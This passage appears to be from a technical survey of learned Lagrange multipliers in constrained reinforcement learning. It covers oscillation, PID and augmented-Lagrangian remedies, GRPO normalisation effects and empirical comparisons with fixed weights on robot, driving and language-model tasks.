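| 16 | 0.397 | 1.108 | 0.108 |
| 32 | 0.283 | 0.994 | 0.117 |
| 47 | 0.396 | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| 63 | 0.537 | 0.999 | 0.137 |

At step 16 the policy is almost exactly right, but the multiplier is too high and keeps pushing the policy towards brief replies. By the time the multiplier has come back to 1, the policy has overshot. After about 280 steps the path reaches p = 0, which stops it from spreading further. p then swings between 0 and roughly 0.87 for as long as training continues.

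Over the first loop, p averages 0.400 and λ averages 0.994, although no point on the loop is within 0.1 of the solution. The constraint nearly holds on average because of the update rule. Each step changes λ by 0.1 times the current violation, so the average violation over T steps equals the total change in λ divided by 0.1T. If λ stays within a fixed range and never hits zero, this average goes to zero as T grows.

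Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. Li and colleagues show that in games of this kind, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the two sides affect each other (here, σ = 1). A step size of 0.01 reduces the growth in distance from 37% per loop to about 3%, but each loop then takes 628 steps.

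### Deploying an average policy

An average policy is a random choice among checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call it a mixture policy. To use one, a developer would pick a checkpoint at random for each prompt and generate the whole reply with it.

Redrawing the checkpoint at every token would give a different result. Suppose a reply has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. One checkpoint always gets both right, another always gets both wrong, and each is equally likely to be drawn. Drawing once per reply gives an average reward of 0.5, but drawing separately for each token gives 0.25, because half of the replies then combine a right token with a wrong one.

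Averaging the checkpoints' parameters isn't equivalent either. Suppose one checkpoint picks A 99.9% of the time and three others pick it 20% of the time. Choosing one of the four at random gives A 40% of the time. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, averaging it across the four gives A 67% of the time.

Storage is manageable because, with one constraint, some mixture of at most two checkpoints does at least as well as the average of them all. A developer could keep one that exceeds the threshold and one that misses it. The larger problem is that, if the constraint limits harmful replies, the mixture sends some users to a model that is more harmful than allowed and others to one that is needlessly cautious. Deploying a single network avoids this, but Li and colleagues point out that developers normally deploy the last one that training produced.

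### Rates for policies instead of occupancy measures

Training adjusts action probabilities, or the parameters that determine them, and the problem is no longer concave in those variables. In the two-token example, if x and y are the probabilities of getting each token right, the average reward is xy. Halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.25, but a concave function would be at least 0.5 there, the average of its values at the two endpoints. Strong duality still holds, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, because it depends only on which combinations of average rewards are attainable. But the regret argument no longer applies directly to gradient steps on the parameters.

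Ding and colleagues recovered the guarantee with the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change rather than by how much the parameters do. For a softmax table, which has one adjustable number for every state and action, the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(η_1 A(s, a) / (1 − γ))

where A is the mixed advantage from joint training and η_1 the step size. Online-learning theory calls this the multiplicative weights update and had long used it as a no-regret method. The multiplier follows the usual rule, with a cap of 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

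Summaries of the resulting rates disagree, partly because the work has two versions. The extended version, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), improves one rate and changes several constants. In the table, T is the number of rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Policy and method | Average loss of task reward | Average violation |
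| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax table, natural gradient (2020) | 4 / ((1 − γ)²√T) | (1/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T) |
| Softmax table, natural gradient (2022) | 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T) | (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T) |
| General policies, natural gradient (2020) | order 1/√T, plus an error | order 1/T^(1/4), plus an error |
| General policies, natural gradient (2022) | order 1/√T, plus an error | order 1/√T, plus an error |
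| Table of probabilities, plain gradient (2022) | order 1/T^(1/4) | order 1/T^(1/4) |

The bounds for softmax tables don't depend on the number of states or actions. For the two-response problem with γ = 0 and ξ = 0.4, the 2020 version bounds the loss by 4/√T and the violation by 4.1/√T, so it takes about 168,000 rounds to guarantee that both are below 0.01. This is a worst-case figure. In an experiment on a random problem with 20 states and 10 actions, the loss and the violation both fell quickly.

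For general policies, including neural networks, the error term depends on how closely the policy class can follow the ideal update, and more training doesn't remove its effect on the task reward. The 2020 paper gives a slower rate for the constraint violation here because strong duality may fail for a restricted class of policies. Halving the violation can take 16 times as many rounds under that rate, compared with 4 times under the improved rate.

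The plain-gradient result is also weaker because its bound grows with the number of states and actions, and because the starting policy must earn at least as much task reward as the constrained optimum. PPO and GRPO, the standard methods for language models, are neither plain gradient nor exact natural gradient methods, so these theorems don't cover them directly.

### Violations that cancel

Every entry in that table is an average over rounds, and Ding and colleagues average the violations before discarding negative values. A round that more than meets the threshold can therefore offset one that misses it.

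In the two-response problem, suppose the policy alternates between p = 0.8 and p = 0. The share of brief replies then alternates between 20% and 100%, which averages to the required 60%, and the task reward averages 0.4, the optimum. Both average errors are zero, but no checkpoint is good by itself, because half violate the constraint badly and the other half earn no task reward.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that such behaviour isn't safe and use a stricter measure. Strong regret adds up only the positive parts of the errors:

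Σ max{0, θ − v_1(π_t)} for the constraint, and Σ max{0, v_0(π⋆) − v_0(π_t)} for the task reward

In the alternating example, both sums grow by 0.4 every two rounds. If strong regret grows only as √T, at most about √T/ε rounds can violate the constraint by more than ε. A checkpoint chosen at random from a long run will then probably satisfy the constraint to within ε, so one can use a single network.

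Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether Lagrangian methods could achieve sublinear strong regret. The 2023 paper gives an algorithm with strong regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs a policy known in advance to satisfy every constraint by a margin, and it first runs that policy to learn about the environment. In 2024, Müller and colleagues achieved sublinear strong regret with a regularised form of joint training that doesn't require knowing such a policy in advance. Both results cover problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps.

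Müller and colleagues motivate strong regret with vehicles and drones, which can crash while they are still learning. Driving too carefully in the next round doesn't undo a crash. A language model usually doesn't talk to real users during training, so violations then matter less. For language models, the more serious consequence of cancellation is that good averages don't imply that any saved model is good.

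### Which side should move slowly?

Another way to seek convergence is to use a two-timescale method, which gives the two updates step sizes of different orders. One side then moves so slowly that the other can adjust fully to the slower side's current position.

Szepesvári argues that the policy should be updated more slowly than the multipliers. If the multipliers adjust fully to each policy, a policy that violates a constraint receives a very large penalty, and one that meets every constraint receives none. Improving the policy slowly against these multipliers leads to the constrained solution. If the policy instead adjusts fully to each multiplier, it jumps to whichever response currently scores higher. The multiplier can then settle at its optimal value while the policy keeps jumping between responses.

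He illustrates this with a simulation of essentially the same two-response problem, with a threshold of 0.5, in which only the slowly updated variable reaches its optimal value. When the step sizes at update k are 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier, the policy converges and the multiplier doesn't. When he swaps the step sizes, the multiplier converges and the policy keeps moving between its extremes.

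The earlier calculation helps explain the result. If the policy's step size is a and the multiplier's is b, both small, the path in the two-response problem is roughly an ellipse, and p swings √(a/b) times as far as λ. The policy therefore swings a tenth as far as the multiplier when b = 100a, and ten times as far when a = 100b. In the simulation b/a keeps growing, so the policy's swing keeps shrinking, but only in proportion to k^(−1/8) while both variables stay away from their limits. Halving the swing therefore takes 256 times as many updates. Szepesvári finds the slow convergence worrying and lists a full proof that the method works as an open problem.

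Most of the theoretical literature makes the opposite choice. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), for example, requires the policy's step size to be much larger than the multiplier's. Szepesvári says this arrangement "just cannot work" and names papers by Vivek Borkar, by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, and by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor that use it. He suspects these researchers chose it because it simplifies the analysis and lets them reuse existing algorithms for ordinary decision problems.

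Some proofs nevertheless cover the case where the multiplier is updated slowly. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019) states that the policy and the multipliers converge to a saddle point if training starts close enough to a local optimum. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) assumes that training settles on a unique policy for each setting of the multipliers, and that this policy changes continuously with the multipliers.

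The two-response problem violates that last assumption because its best policy jumps at λ = 1. With a KL penalty, the assumption holds again, since each λ has a single best policy π_λ that changes smoothly with λ. The multiplier can then slowly descend the dual function while the policy follows π_λ, and both converge if the policy stays close enough to π_λ.

The earlier example with task reward −x² shows the same effect of curvature. With small steps, x and λ settle without circling if the multiplier's step size is smaller than the policy's, and circle inwards if it is larger. Szepesvári's objection is therefore right for problems without curvature but too strong for language-model training with a KL penalty. If the penalty is weak, though, small changes in λ still shift the policy a lot, so λ has to settle very precisely before the policy does.

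Practice often differs from the theory that papers cite for it. Baelde (2026) points out in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* that the general two-timescale theorem doesn't specify whether the policy or the multiplier should be slow, and that Borkar noted the roles could be reversed. Baelde also looked up the default settings in three widely used libraries for constrained reinforcement learning. All three use a policy step size of 0.0003, with a multiplier step size of 0.05 in one and 0.035 in the other two. The multiplier's step size is therefore 117 to 167 times the policy's, although Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds.

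The practical motive is that a slow multiplier leaves a constraint violated for a long time. These defaults resemble Szepesvári's recommendation, but they don't have a convergence guarantee, because his argument requires step sizes that shrink towards zero at different rates and the libraries' ratio is fixed. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that the final policy can converge with the policy and the multiplier on the same timescale if the updates either include terms that add curvature to the Lagrangian or extrapolate from recent gradients.

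## What destabilises the multipliers in practice, and how are they tuned?

Problems with learned multipliers usually have engineering causes. Some multipliers change too late after a constraint is violated, and others have an effect on the policy that doesn't match their value. Researchers developed most of the remedies on simulated robots, and many carry over to language models. Training language models with GRPO adds another problem, because its normalisation changes the effect of a multiplier.

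### Delay and overshoot

The standard rule sets the multiplier by adding up past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that control engineers call this integral control. The sum is largest when the policy first meets its constraint, so the multiplier peaks just as the violation reaches zero, and the policy overshoots. The multiplier therefore trails the violation by a quarter of a cycle. In the two-response run, for example, the multiplier was near its highest value at step 16, when the policy was almost right.

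Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats training as a damped spring. With small steps, the policy's parameters x follow

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here x′ and x″ are the speed and acceleration of the parameters, f is the quantity that training minimises, g is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, and α is the multiplier's step size. The matrix A contains the curvature of f and g and acts as friction. The two-response problem has no curvature, so A is zero and nothing damps the oscillation.

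Their remedy was PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard method in engineering. For a measured cost J with an upper limit d, each round computes

Δ = J − d

I ← max{0, I + Δ}

λ = max{0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J − J_previous)}

The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost even while the cost is below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard rule. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can only increase the friction.

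Suppose the limit is 50, K_I is 0.01 and the accumulated sum I is 100 when the cost is 60. The standard rule gives λ = 1. If the cost then drops to 40, the sum falls to 90 and λ is still 0.9, although the policy is well inside its limit. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 gives λ = 1.5 at the higher cost and 0.4 at the lower one.

In the two-response problem, a proportional term turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With the same step sizes and starting point as before and K_P = 1, the policy is at p = 0.406 and the multiplier at 1.003 after 63 steps. Under the standard rule, p was 0.537 at that point and the swings were still growing. (Optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the last two gradients, damp the swings in a similar way.)

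Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost when they touch a hazard. In one task, a four-legged robot had a cost limit of 50 per episode. Raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations, but the robot then earned less reward. On a related task, they traced this drop in reward to a multiplier that jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation became indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. A developer could therefore misjudge K_I by a factor of several hundred and still get a usable run.

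These were the best results on the benchmark in 2020, but later evidence is less favourable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues as evidence that PID control often fails to beat the standard rule. In their own experiments, PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the final reward.

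A proportional term also passes measurement noise directly to the multiplier. If 60% of replies are brief, the share estimated from a batch of 100 replies has a standard error of about 0.05. At K_P = 1, this noise alone moves the multiplier by about 0.05, compared with 0.005 per update under the standard rule with a step size of 0.1. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason.

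### Penalising the squared violation

An older technique from 1969 has much the same damping effect. It adds a penalty on the squared violation to the Lagrangian, which then becomes an augmented Lagrangian. In the two-response problem, near the threshold, this gives

L = p − λ(p − 0.4) − (ρ/2)(p − 0.4)²

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope with respect to p is 1 − [λ + ρ(p − 0.4)], so the expression in square brackets is the weight that the policy actually faces. It rises as soon as p exceeds 0.4, without waiting for λ to catch up.

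The penalty also removes the tie that made fixed weights fail, so at λ = 1, L has a single maximum at p = 0.4. With ρ = 5, an error of 0.02 in λ, in either direction, moves the share of brief replies by only 0.004. Without the penalty, the same error would make the policy jump to "always A" or "always B". The penalty can single out the right policy here, although no fixed reward can, because it depends on the average over many replies, so the weight changes whenever the policy does.

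Zhang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian for the harder problem of satisfying a constraint in every state. Each state needs its own multiplier, so they train a neural network to output one for any state. Sharing a network makes oscillation worse, because correcting the multiplier for one state also changes those for similar states. Their method, ALaM, weights the constraint in each policy update by max{0, λ + ρF}, where λ is the state's current multiplier and F is the violation there. The network learns by regression to output the same value as the next multiplier, but trains only once every 200 policy updates. If violations remain large, the penalty coefficient ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

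On eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods tested. A version that kept the squared penalty but trained the network by ordinary gradient steps oscillated more, so the penalty alone was not enough to stabilise training. Another augmented-Lagrangian method gained stability but lost reward.

Training a language model with one multiplier per reward model doesn't require the regression step, but it could use the squared penalty. The robot results are only indirect evidence that this would help. The convergence proof for ALaM doesn't show that it would either, because the proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy. That assumption fails even in the earlier two-token example, where the average reward was xy.

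### Step sizes that depend on the multiplier

A large multiplier makes the policy's updates larger, so a learning rate that suits the start of a run may be too high once the multiplier has grown. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) showed this by holding the multiplier fixed on a simulated driving task. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was 1, but worse when it was 5.

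A larger λ requires a smaller step because the gradient can change faster as the policy moves. If L_R bounds this rate of change for the task reward and L_C bounds it for the cost, then L_R + λL_C bounds it for the combined objective. Chen and colleagues derive two step sizes from this, one proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C) and the other to its square. They assume the Lagrangian is strongly convex, but acknowledge that it generally isn't in reinforcement learning.

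Because the bounds are expensive to estimate, the practical version uses

η = 0.001 / (λ + 3) or η = 0.015 / (λ + 6)²

As the multiplier λ rises from 0 to 5, the first formula lowers the learning rate from 0.00033 to 0.000125, and the second lowers it from 0.00042 to 0.00012. A PID rule updates λ.

Chen and colleagues compared the formulas with four constant learning rates on four tasks, using five seeds each. The adaptive rates did better than every constant rate on two tasks and about as well as the best of them on the other two. On one task they also scaled each learning rate to between 0.2 and 4 times its default. Across these settings, the average return was 514 for the constant rate, with a standard deviation of 41, and 531 for the squared formula, with a standard deviation of 15.

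The average cost was 9.0 with the constant rate, 9.9 with the squared formula and 11.0 with the simpler one, against a limit of 10. Adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning on this task, but they didn't make the policy safer.

Stooke and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. With plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 + λ). The division has less effect with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam already divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Lowering the learning rate directly works with either optimiser.

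The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the task reward is multiplied by 10, the optimal multiplier grows tenfold, and K_P, K_I and K_D must grow tenfold too for training to behave as before. Stooke and colleagues avoided this retuning by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then followed nearly the same course when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller. This rescaling would be useful with learned reward models, since their scales are often arbitrary.

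### Bounds on the weights

Some update rules let a multiplier rise far more easily than it falls. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that has to finish a trip with its battery close to a target charge. Their multiplier rises whenever any run in the batch misses the target and falls only when every run meets it. If 10% of runs miss, a batch of 32 has no misses only 3% of the time, so the multiplier would rise after almost every batch. They therefore cap it at a fixed maximum, but a cap that is too low leaves the constraint violated.

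Moskovitz and colleagues used smooth bounds in the dialogue experiments. For inequality constraints, they passed each multiplier μ through a sigmoid to get a weight w between 0 and 1. With one constraint, the mixed advantage is (1 − w)A_0 + wA_1. The ratio w/(1 − w) can still take any positive value, so the sigmoid limits the size of the update without limiting how much the constraint can count relative to the task reward.

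With two constraints, the weight on the task reward is 2 − w_1 − w_2, and the relative weights are limited. If the policy easily satisfies the second constraint, w_2 falls towards 0. The first constraint's weight relative to the task reward is then at most 1/(2 − 1 − 0) = 1. If satisfying the first constraint requires a multiplier of 1.4, training can't reach that value, however long the violation lasts.

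Girgis and colleagues avoid this limit with a softmax. Each constraint has an adjustable number z_k, the task reward has z_R, and the weights are

λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_R) + Σ exp(z_j)]

The task reward gets the remaining weight, so the weights sum to 1. A badly violated constraint can take almost all the weight. But if no policy can satisfy that constraint, its weight keeps growing at the expense of the others. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single infeasible constraint can stall training completely, and suggest tightening the thresholds gradually.

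Another drawback of smooth bounds is that a weight moves slowly near its limit. Under the sigmoid, the update to μ contains the factor w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at w = 0.99. Suppose a score exceeds its threshold by a steady 0.1 and the step size is 1. A weight of 0.9 then takes about 130 updates to fall to 0.5, and a weight of 0.99 takes about 1,080. An old violation therefore keeps influencing the policy's training long after the policy has met the constraint. Dai and colleagues avoided this on Alpaca-7B by clipping the multiplier, which then moves at full speed until it reaches its limit.

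### Momentum and poor early value estimates

The optimiser can also add delay. Momentum makes each step depend partly on previous steps, which often helps when training a network but is harmful for a multiplier whose gradient keeps changing sign. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum made the weights "sticky", so they stayed high after the policy met its constraints and low after it violated them. They used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.1 for the multipliers.

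For example, suppose a score has been 0.1 below its threshold for a long time and then jumps to 0.1 above it. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the multiplier keeps rising for six updates after the jump and takes 14 in total to return to where it was. With a momentum of 0.1, it starts to fall immediately.

Poor value estimates can move the multiplier in the wrong direction. The multiplier update can use the predictions of PPO's auxiliary (value) networks in place of measured scores, but these predictions are inaccurate early in training. If the network predicts an intent score of 0.55 when the replies average 0.40, and the threshold is 0.48, the update lowers a multiplier that it should raise. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the rewards that each reply collected from the current token onwards instead. For their PPO comparison on a driving task, Girgis and colleagues trained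 the value network for 200 steps before updating the policy.

Rownak and colleagues removed the value network. Their trips last 3,605 steps and the battery constraint applies only at the end, so the network's prediction errors would build up over the trip. They instead compare each run with the average of the other runs in the batch, as GRPO does. On average in the sustained phase, the method kept 75.4% of runs within the battery limits, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a learned multiplier, and its return was within 3.7% of the optimum. But removing the value network was only one of several changes. The method also ranks runs by how well they meet the constraint, and the results were worse without the ranking.

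### How GRPO changes the meaning of a weight

The simplest way to add constraints to GRPO is to combine the rewards first and then standardise the total within each group of answers,

S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k

where R is the task reward and C_k is a cost. As noted earlier, each standardised component then has an effective weight of λ_k σ_k / σ_S, where σ_k is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is that of the total.

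Suppose two signals each have a multiplier of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their weighted sum, σ_S, is about 0.255, and the effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20, a ratio of about 5 to 1. A yes-or-no score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when 99% of them pass, so the ratio can shift during training even if the multipliers stay the same.

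This is a distortion if the developer expects equal multipliers to give both signals equal influence on the update. But if a multiplier is an exchange rate between points on two scales, a signal that varies five times as much should have more influence, and the ratio of influence between the two signals is the same in an ordinary Lagrangian.

Dividing by σ_S causes a further problem under either interpretation. Suppose the task reward has a weight of 0.02 because satisfying a constraint requires nearly all the weight. If all the answers in a group satisfy the constraint, they differ only in task reward, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.02 σ_R. Dividing by it cancels the 0.02, so the task reward has the same effect in that group as if its weight were 1.

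Girgis and colleagues analyse the coupling in a sensitivity theorem. They hold a group of samples fixed and ask how the policy update g changes with z_k, the number behind one constraint's weight. In a slightly simplified form, the answer is

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k [ −N_k / σ_S + D Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S³ ]

N_k is the update that would raise cost k, and D is the combined update before the division by σ_S. (The original formula has another sum, which equals zero because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the standardised total unchanged.)

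The N_k term strengthens the push against cost k, as intended. The covariance term has a side effect on the other components, the size of which depends on how the scores vary together in that group.

Their remedy is to standardise each component before applying the weights:

A = λ_R (R − mean of R) / σ_R − Σ λ_k (C_k − mean of C_k) / σ_k

The weights now keep their relative sizes and affect each other only because the softmax makes them add up to 1. In the group where every answer satisfies the constraint, a task weight of 0.02 stays 0.02.

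However, standardising separately can magnify small differences. If one answer out of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.9, whether the rule is trivial or important. When continuous scores are nearly identical, dividing by their standard deviation can also turn noise into a strong signal. Rownak and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum divisor proportional to the average size of the returns.

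### Tests on a grid, on roads and on arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of calculation in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Lava covered a fifth of the squares, and an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding it and keeping its battery charged. The limits were a rate of 1% each for lava contact and low battery, and training lasted 512,000 episodes.

When the researchers summed the rewards first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier, and at one point the goal and the lava swapped order of importance. When the researchers standardised first, the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and the five seeds were more consistent. The agent could then take small risks that helped it reach the goal.

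A test with fixed weights had a similar outcome. When the researchers summed first, a lava weight of 0.01 eliminated nearly all avoidable lava contact. One would expect this if every run reaches the goal in many groups, since lava is then the main difference between the runs and the training signal against it is nearly full strength.

The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. The mathematics experiment used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The task reward favoured short answers, while correctness and two formatting rules were constraints.

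| Measure | Sum first, then standardise | Standardise first, then sum | PPO with learned multipliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Stays on drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Correct answers, 1.5B model | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers, 3B model | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
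| Correct answers, 7B model | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Tokens per answer, 7B model | 120 | 257 | 328 |

Standardising first was better than summing first on every driving and correctness measure in the table. The gap was largest for the 7B model, where summing first gave answers less than half as long and lowered correctness by almost 16 percentage points. This is probably because all the 7B model's sampled answers to a problem are often correct. Length is then the only difference within the group, so the push towards short answers has full strength regardless of its weight.

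PPO with learned multipliers scored slightly higher on the synthetic driving scenes and on correctness with the 7B model. It doesn't standardise within groups, but it needs value networks, which make training require more compute.

Neither GRPO variant reached the 99% target for staying on the drivable area. On GSM8K, the correctness thresholds were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Girgis and colleagues say the models met these thresholds on the training problems, but on the test problems even the better variant fell 4 to 10 percentage points short.

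The multipliers may also have barely moved in the GSM8K runs. Girgis and colleagues updated them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than about its learning rate per update. If each update used 32 prompts, four passes through roughly 7,500 training problems would take fewer than 1,000 updates. The inputs to the softmax could then have moved by only about 0.1, which changes the weights very little. In that case, the gap between the two GRPO variants comes almost entirely from the order of calculation, not from learning the weights.

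### The remedy changes the Lagrangian

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardising first does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The difference can be large when some prompts matter more than others.

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, answer A earned a task reward between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the prompt, and answer B satisfied the constraint. The best policy chose B on the 600 prompts where A's reward was lowest. But if the group's task rewards are standardised separately on each prompt, A's standardised lead over B is the same whether A earns 0.5 or 1.5. The policy therefore moves towards A on every prompt or B on every prompt, depending on which weight is larger.

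A learned multiplier could still hold the average at 60% B, but only by mixing A and B in the same proportion on every prompt. The average task reward would then be 0.40, compared with 0.52 for the best policy. Summing first avoids this error because it compares A's actual task reward with λ, and dividing by a positive number can't reverse the result.

Standardising first is therefore safer when the size of a reward carries little information, as with many yes-or-no checks, and riskier when a reward model's scores show how much is at stake on each prompt. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over many prompts, rather than within each group, would correct mismatched scales and preserve the Lagrangian up to a change of units. But it would remove the within-group normalisation that GRPO normally uses to keep the size of its updates steady.

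A multiplier learned after separate standardisation also can't be used as an exchange rate between the raw rewards, because the weight on cost k in raw units is λ_k / σ_k, which varies between prompts and over time. A developer who copied the final λ_k into an ordinary weighted sum would be training on a different objective.

### What to log

A developer should plot every multiplier alongside its constraint value at each update. If a multiplier repeatedly peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the constraint violation does, the multiplier update is probably too slow or needs a proportional term. If a multiplier stays at its upper limit while the violation continues, the limit may be too low or the threshold impossible to meet.

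Sometimes the policy hardly responds to a high multiplier, as Girgis and colleagues found in the driving run that summed the scores first. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to 1, yet compliance remained below 99% throughout, while progress along the route kept improving even though its weight was near zero. A plot of the multipliers alone would have suggested that the constraint was strongly influencing the policy. With GRPO, it therefore helps to also log the effective weights and the share of groups in which each score doesn't vary.

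In the run that standardised first, compliance with the drivable area improved within about 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500, collisions became more frequent, and the collision multiplier rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier fell. The collision multiplier was working correctly in response to a new problem, but someone who saw only the total reward could easily mistake this for instability.

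The constraint values should come from measured scores in their original units. Value estimates can be wrong early in training, and a standardised score always averages zero within its group, so it can't show whether the policy meets the threshold.

Each seed also needs its own curve, because averaging can hide oscillation. If five runs each swing by 0.1 around a threshold, a fifth of a cycle apart, their average is a flat line at the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted a single All-PPO run for this reason. A single-run curve also shows where in the cycle training stopped, and so whether the saved policy meets its constraints.

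## Do learned multipliers beat fixed ones elsewhere, and through what mechanism?

Learned multipliers usually do at least as well as the fixed weights they were compared with in experiments on simulated robots, a simulated power plant and language models. Most of the advantage seems to come from finding a suitable weight without a search. There is less evidence that changing the weight during training helps in itself, and the strongest evidence comes from an experiment on the length of mathematical answers.

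### A sweep of fixed multipliers on simulated robots

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough direct comparison in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The October 2025 version covers four tasks in which a simple robot moves around a plane and incurs a cost for touching things it should avoid. The March 2026 revision adds four tasks in which a simulated walking robot must run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

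For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per value. They plotted average cost against the multiplier, smoothed the curve, and took λ* to be the multiplier at which it crossed the cost limit. Then they compared training with the multiplier fixed at λ* to two ways of learning it, the standard rule and a PID rule.

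In the first version, with a cost limit of 25, the standard rule matched the result at λ* on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to training proceeding very differently under the two methods.

The revision tests two cost limits per task, which gives 16 comparisons. Among the methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, a learned multiplier had the highest return in 13 comparisons and the fixed multiplier in 2. In the remaining comparison, no method met the limit.

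| Robot and cost limit | Fixed λ*: return (cost) | Best learned rule within the limit: return (cost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6) | 1,683 (25) |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669 (3) | 3,128 (23) |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862 (5) | 2,965 (17) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (1) | 3,332 (19) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker, 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 3,366 (387) |
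| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) |

With a cost limit of 25, the fixed-multiplier runs stayed far below the limit. With a limit of 400, three of the four exceeded it. The fixed multiplier therefore did worse mainly because it missed the target, which Spoor and colleagues attribute partly to the smoothing. For the hopper at a limit of 400, the chosen λ* was 0.07, below every value in the sweep.

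A method can miss the cost target without making a worse trade-off between return and cost. Spoor and colleagues report that fixed and learned multipliers give results near the same frontier of return against cost, and that no method is consistently best. On the half-cheetah task with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had a higher average return and a lower average cost than either method of learning it.

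The sweep also shows that the same fixed multiplier can produce very different policies across seeds. In that half-cheetah case, the fixed runs had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, while the standard deviations for the two learned rules were 191 and 62. Unlike a fixed multiplier, a learned one can adjust to each run.

Learning the multiplier also takes much less compute. At about 23 processor core-hours per run, sweeping fixed multipliers on one task took 5,750 core-hours, compared with 230 for ten runs of a learned rule. However, the learned rule needs new runs for each cost limit, while a single sweep covers every limit a developer might want.

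### A power plant and a safer chatbot

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to set the output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor. The output should follow electricity demand while one temperature stays above a minimum and another stays below a maximum. Each constraint has a multiplier that starts at zero and can only rise.

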